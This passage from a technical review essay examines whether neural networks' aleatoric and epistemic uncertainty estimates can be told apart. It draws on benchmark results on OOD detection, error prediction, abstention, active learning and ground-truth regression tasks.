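The two groups also measured different things. De Jong and colleagues tested how adding label noise or removing training data changes the average estimates, while Mucsányi and colleagues compared the estimates across the images of one dataset. In de Jong and colleagues' ImageNet ensemble, the average epistemic part hardly responded to label noise, but ranking individual images by either the epistemic or the aleatoric part could still have given nearly the same order.

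### Each part on the other's task

A more direct test is whether each part outperforms the other on the task for which theory favours it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) bases its measure of entanglement on this comparison.

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with versions that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted enough to lower accuracy by 27%. For almost every method, the aleatoric part was better than the epistemic part at detecting the corrupted images. The epistemic part predicted human disagreement notably well.

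The first result is weaker evidence against the split than it seems. Blurring a photograph removes detail and may make its label more ambiguous, in which case a correct aleatoric estimate would also rise. That explanation doesn't apply to the second result, although the natural correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty accounts for some of it.

No method predicted human disagreement especially well. For each method, Mucsányi and colleagues used the best of up to 14 ways to turn its output into a single score, but almost all the rank correlations, including the one for an ordinary network, still fell between 0.37 and 0.46. Nobody knows how high the correlation could go, given the noise in the votes.

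The benchmark also included a small test of training-set size. Mucsányi and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and averaged each part over the test images:

| Method | Aleatoric, 10% of data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 10% of data | Epistemic, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.037 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.037 |
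| Method of Sensoy et al. | 1.701 | 0.716 | 0.296 | 0.083 |
| Posterior Network | 0.480 | 0.118 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The epistemic part fell with more training data, as it should. The aleatoric part also fell, although the test images had not changed. De Jong and colleagues had found that the aleatoric part rose, but they trained for more epochs on the smaller training sets, so the direction may depend on the training schedule. For the method of Sensoy et al., the two parts had a correlation of 0.9993, so they gave practically the same information about the test images.

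#### Two separate estimators

Mucsányi and colleagues found one pair of aleatoric and epistemic scores with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric score was the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The epistemic score came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far the network's features for an image lie from the average features of each class. This method was the best OOD detector in the main test, and its score was unrelated to human disagreement.

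They see such pairs as a promising direction, and as evidence that the high correlations are not inherent in ImageNet. The evidence is limited, because two scores can also be unrelated if one of them does not measure uncertainty about the label at all. The Mahalanobis method used a small classifier, trained on examples with the same corruptions as the test, to recognise corrupted images. The method's lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger, and at the two strongest levels it did worse than an ordinary network. It was also poor at telling correct predictions from wrong ones on ordinary photographs. The pair could still be useful to someone who knows which kind of corruption to expect.

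### Predicting errors and avoiding them

Posterior Networks and the method of Sensoy et al. had one clear success in the benchmark. Their scores separated wrong predictions from right ones considerably better than those of other methods, most of which were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network. But this advantage disappeared when the networks could abstain on the images with the most uncertain predictions.

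These two results are compatible, because the AUROC compares a network's errors with its own correct predictions and takes no account of how many errors it makes. Suppose two networks each classify ten photographs:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 8 | 6 |
| AUROC for its own errors | 0.875 | 1 |
| Accuracy after abstaining on the two least certain | 87.5% | 75% |

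Network B is less certain about each of its four errors than about any correct prediction, so its AUROC is perfect, but two errors remain after it abstains on the other two. Network A is more certain about one of its errors than about two of its correct predictions, but it is still the better choice because it made fewer errors to begin with.

The Dirichlet networks resembled network B. Mucsányi and colleagues report a trade-off between these networks' accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty scores, and the networks' advantage disappeared when all methods had to reach similar accuracy. The large number of classes also made training harder. With the usual penalty weight, the method of Sensoy et al. could not learn ImageNet at all, so Mucsányi and colleagues reduced the weight to a thousandth of that value.

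Hofman and colleagues found the same weakness in the probly benchmark. They let each network abstain on a growing share of ImageNet images and averaged its accuracy on the rest. An ordinary network was hard to beat, and Posterior Networks and the method of Sensoy et al. were consistently worse. Both were also among the worst in probly's OOD tests. Abstention is a weak test of the split itself, because a network can be wrong when an image is ambiguous or when the network has learned too little. They therefore used total uncertainty for this task.

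### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, the network's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The epistemic part should be the better guide, because it is the only part that more labels can reduce. Hofman and colleagues tested this on two tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10. Each network started with 1,000 labels and received 1,000 more in each of nine or ten rounds.

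On the tabular datasets, choosing examples to label by total uncertainty consistently led to better predictions than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty methods did not beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. None beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which picks the examples whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, but the gap was less clear. Ensembles did best there, mainly because they were better classifiers. With randomly chosen examples, they matched an ordinary network that used margin sampling.

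Mutual information had done better than total uncertainty in the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, so which measure works better seems to depend on the data and the models. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where extra labels are useful. They also point out that the epistemic part may have done badly only because the networks estimated it badly.

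### Tests with other data and known answers

High correlations also occur outside the standard image datasets. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two parts reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network. Easy cases contribute to this because neither part can be negative and the two add up to the total uncertainty, so both must be close to zero whenever the network is almost certain of its prediction. A dataset with many easy cases, such as days with almost no fire risk, will therefore show a positive correlation even if the split works well on the hard ones.

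Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, dealt with the lack of true values by creating data for which they could calculate them. They took the inputs from 13 real tables and generated the outcomes from random functions with known noise. Because they knew how the functions were drawn, they could compute which ones remained plausible given the training data. They compared the estimates of 17 methods with the true values on 312 tasks. All the tasks required predicting a number, so the evidential network among the methods did not use a Dirichlet distribution.

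The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had an average rank correlation of 0.42, with epistemic uncertainty measured as the variance of the plausible functions. The deep ensemble's estimates had a slightly lower correlation of 0.36, while the evidential network's had a correlation of 0.57, which was 0.15 too high. This excess was larger when Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, also counted the error of the network's own prediction as epistemic. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods at estimating either kind of uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the entanglement is less severe than the 2024 benchmark had suggested.

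These results may not carry over to classification. In regression, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can vary independently, but when a classifier is confident, both parts of the entropy split must be close to zero.

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether the methods that best detect OOD inputs give the best epistemic estimates. They trained on white wines and used red wines as OOD inputs. The resulting ranking of methods closely matched the ranking based on true values, but only because red wines lie far from white ones in the data. When they compared wines at equal distances from the training data, the match largely disappeared, and the evidential network moved from last place to fourth of 17.

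*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar result for images with many human labels. It measures regret, the extra loss from using the network's prediction instead of the true label distribution, which is estimated from the human labels. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by how well they estimated regret barely agreed with their ranking on OOD detection (at most 0.18). Rankings from two training runs of the same methods agreed at 0.93, so chance does not explain the difference. On some smaller datasets, two runs agreed only at about 0.5, so low agreement between the tasks is weaker evidence there.

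The same experiments partly justify the high correlations. For networks trained on one label per image, the correlation between true regret and true total loss ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across five datasets, so even a perfect epistemic score would have ranked many of these images much as a perfect total score would.

### A bad formula or a bad second-order distribution

A benchmark of trained networks tests the formula and the network's second-order distribution together. If the epistemic part follows human disagreement, the formula may be unsuitable, or it may be correct and the distribution wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they blame the formulas.

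The earlier two-coin example, which uses exact Bayesian updating, shows that the entropy split does not force the two parts to rank the coins in the same order. After 1,000 tosses each, the fair coin has more aleatoric uncertainty than the biased one but the same epistemic uncertainty. If the fair coin has been tossed only 10 times, it has more of both. The formula and inference method are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data.

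In a Dirichlet network, the second-order distribution may cause the entanglement. If the training loss pushes α0 towards the same value for every familiar input, the mean alone determines both parts. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives an example from Bayesian networks in which the entanglement changed with the network's starting point, although the formulas stayed the same. A network with a restricted, "low-rank" form of weight uncertainty gave the least entangled estimates of the networks compared when trained from scratch, but the most entangled when it started from a pretrained network.

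Trying several formulas on the same networks could help locate the fault. Mucsányi and colleagues tried the entropy split, the Bregman decomposition and a variance-based measure, and found high correlations between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates with all three. But they used the expected entropy as the aleatoric estimate each time, so only the epistemic estimate varied. Another experiment would apply each formula to a second-order distribution known to be correct. Wizgall and colleagues have built such distributions for predicting numbers, but leave classification to future work.
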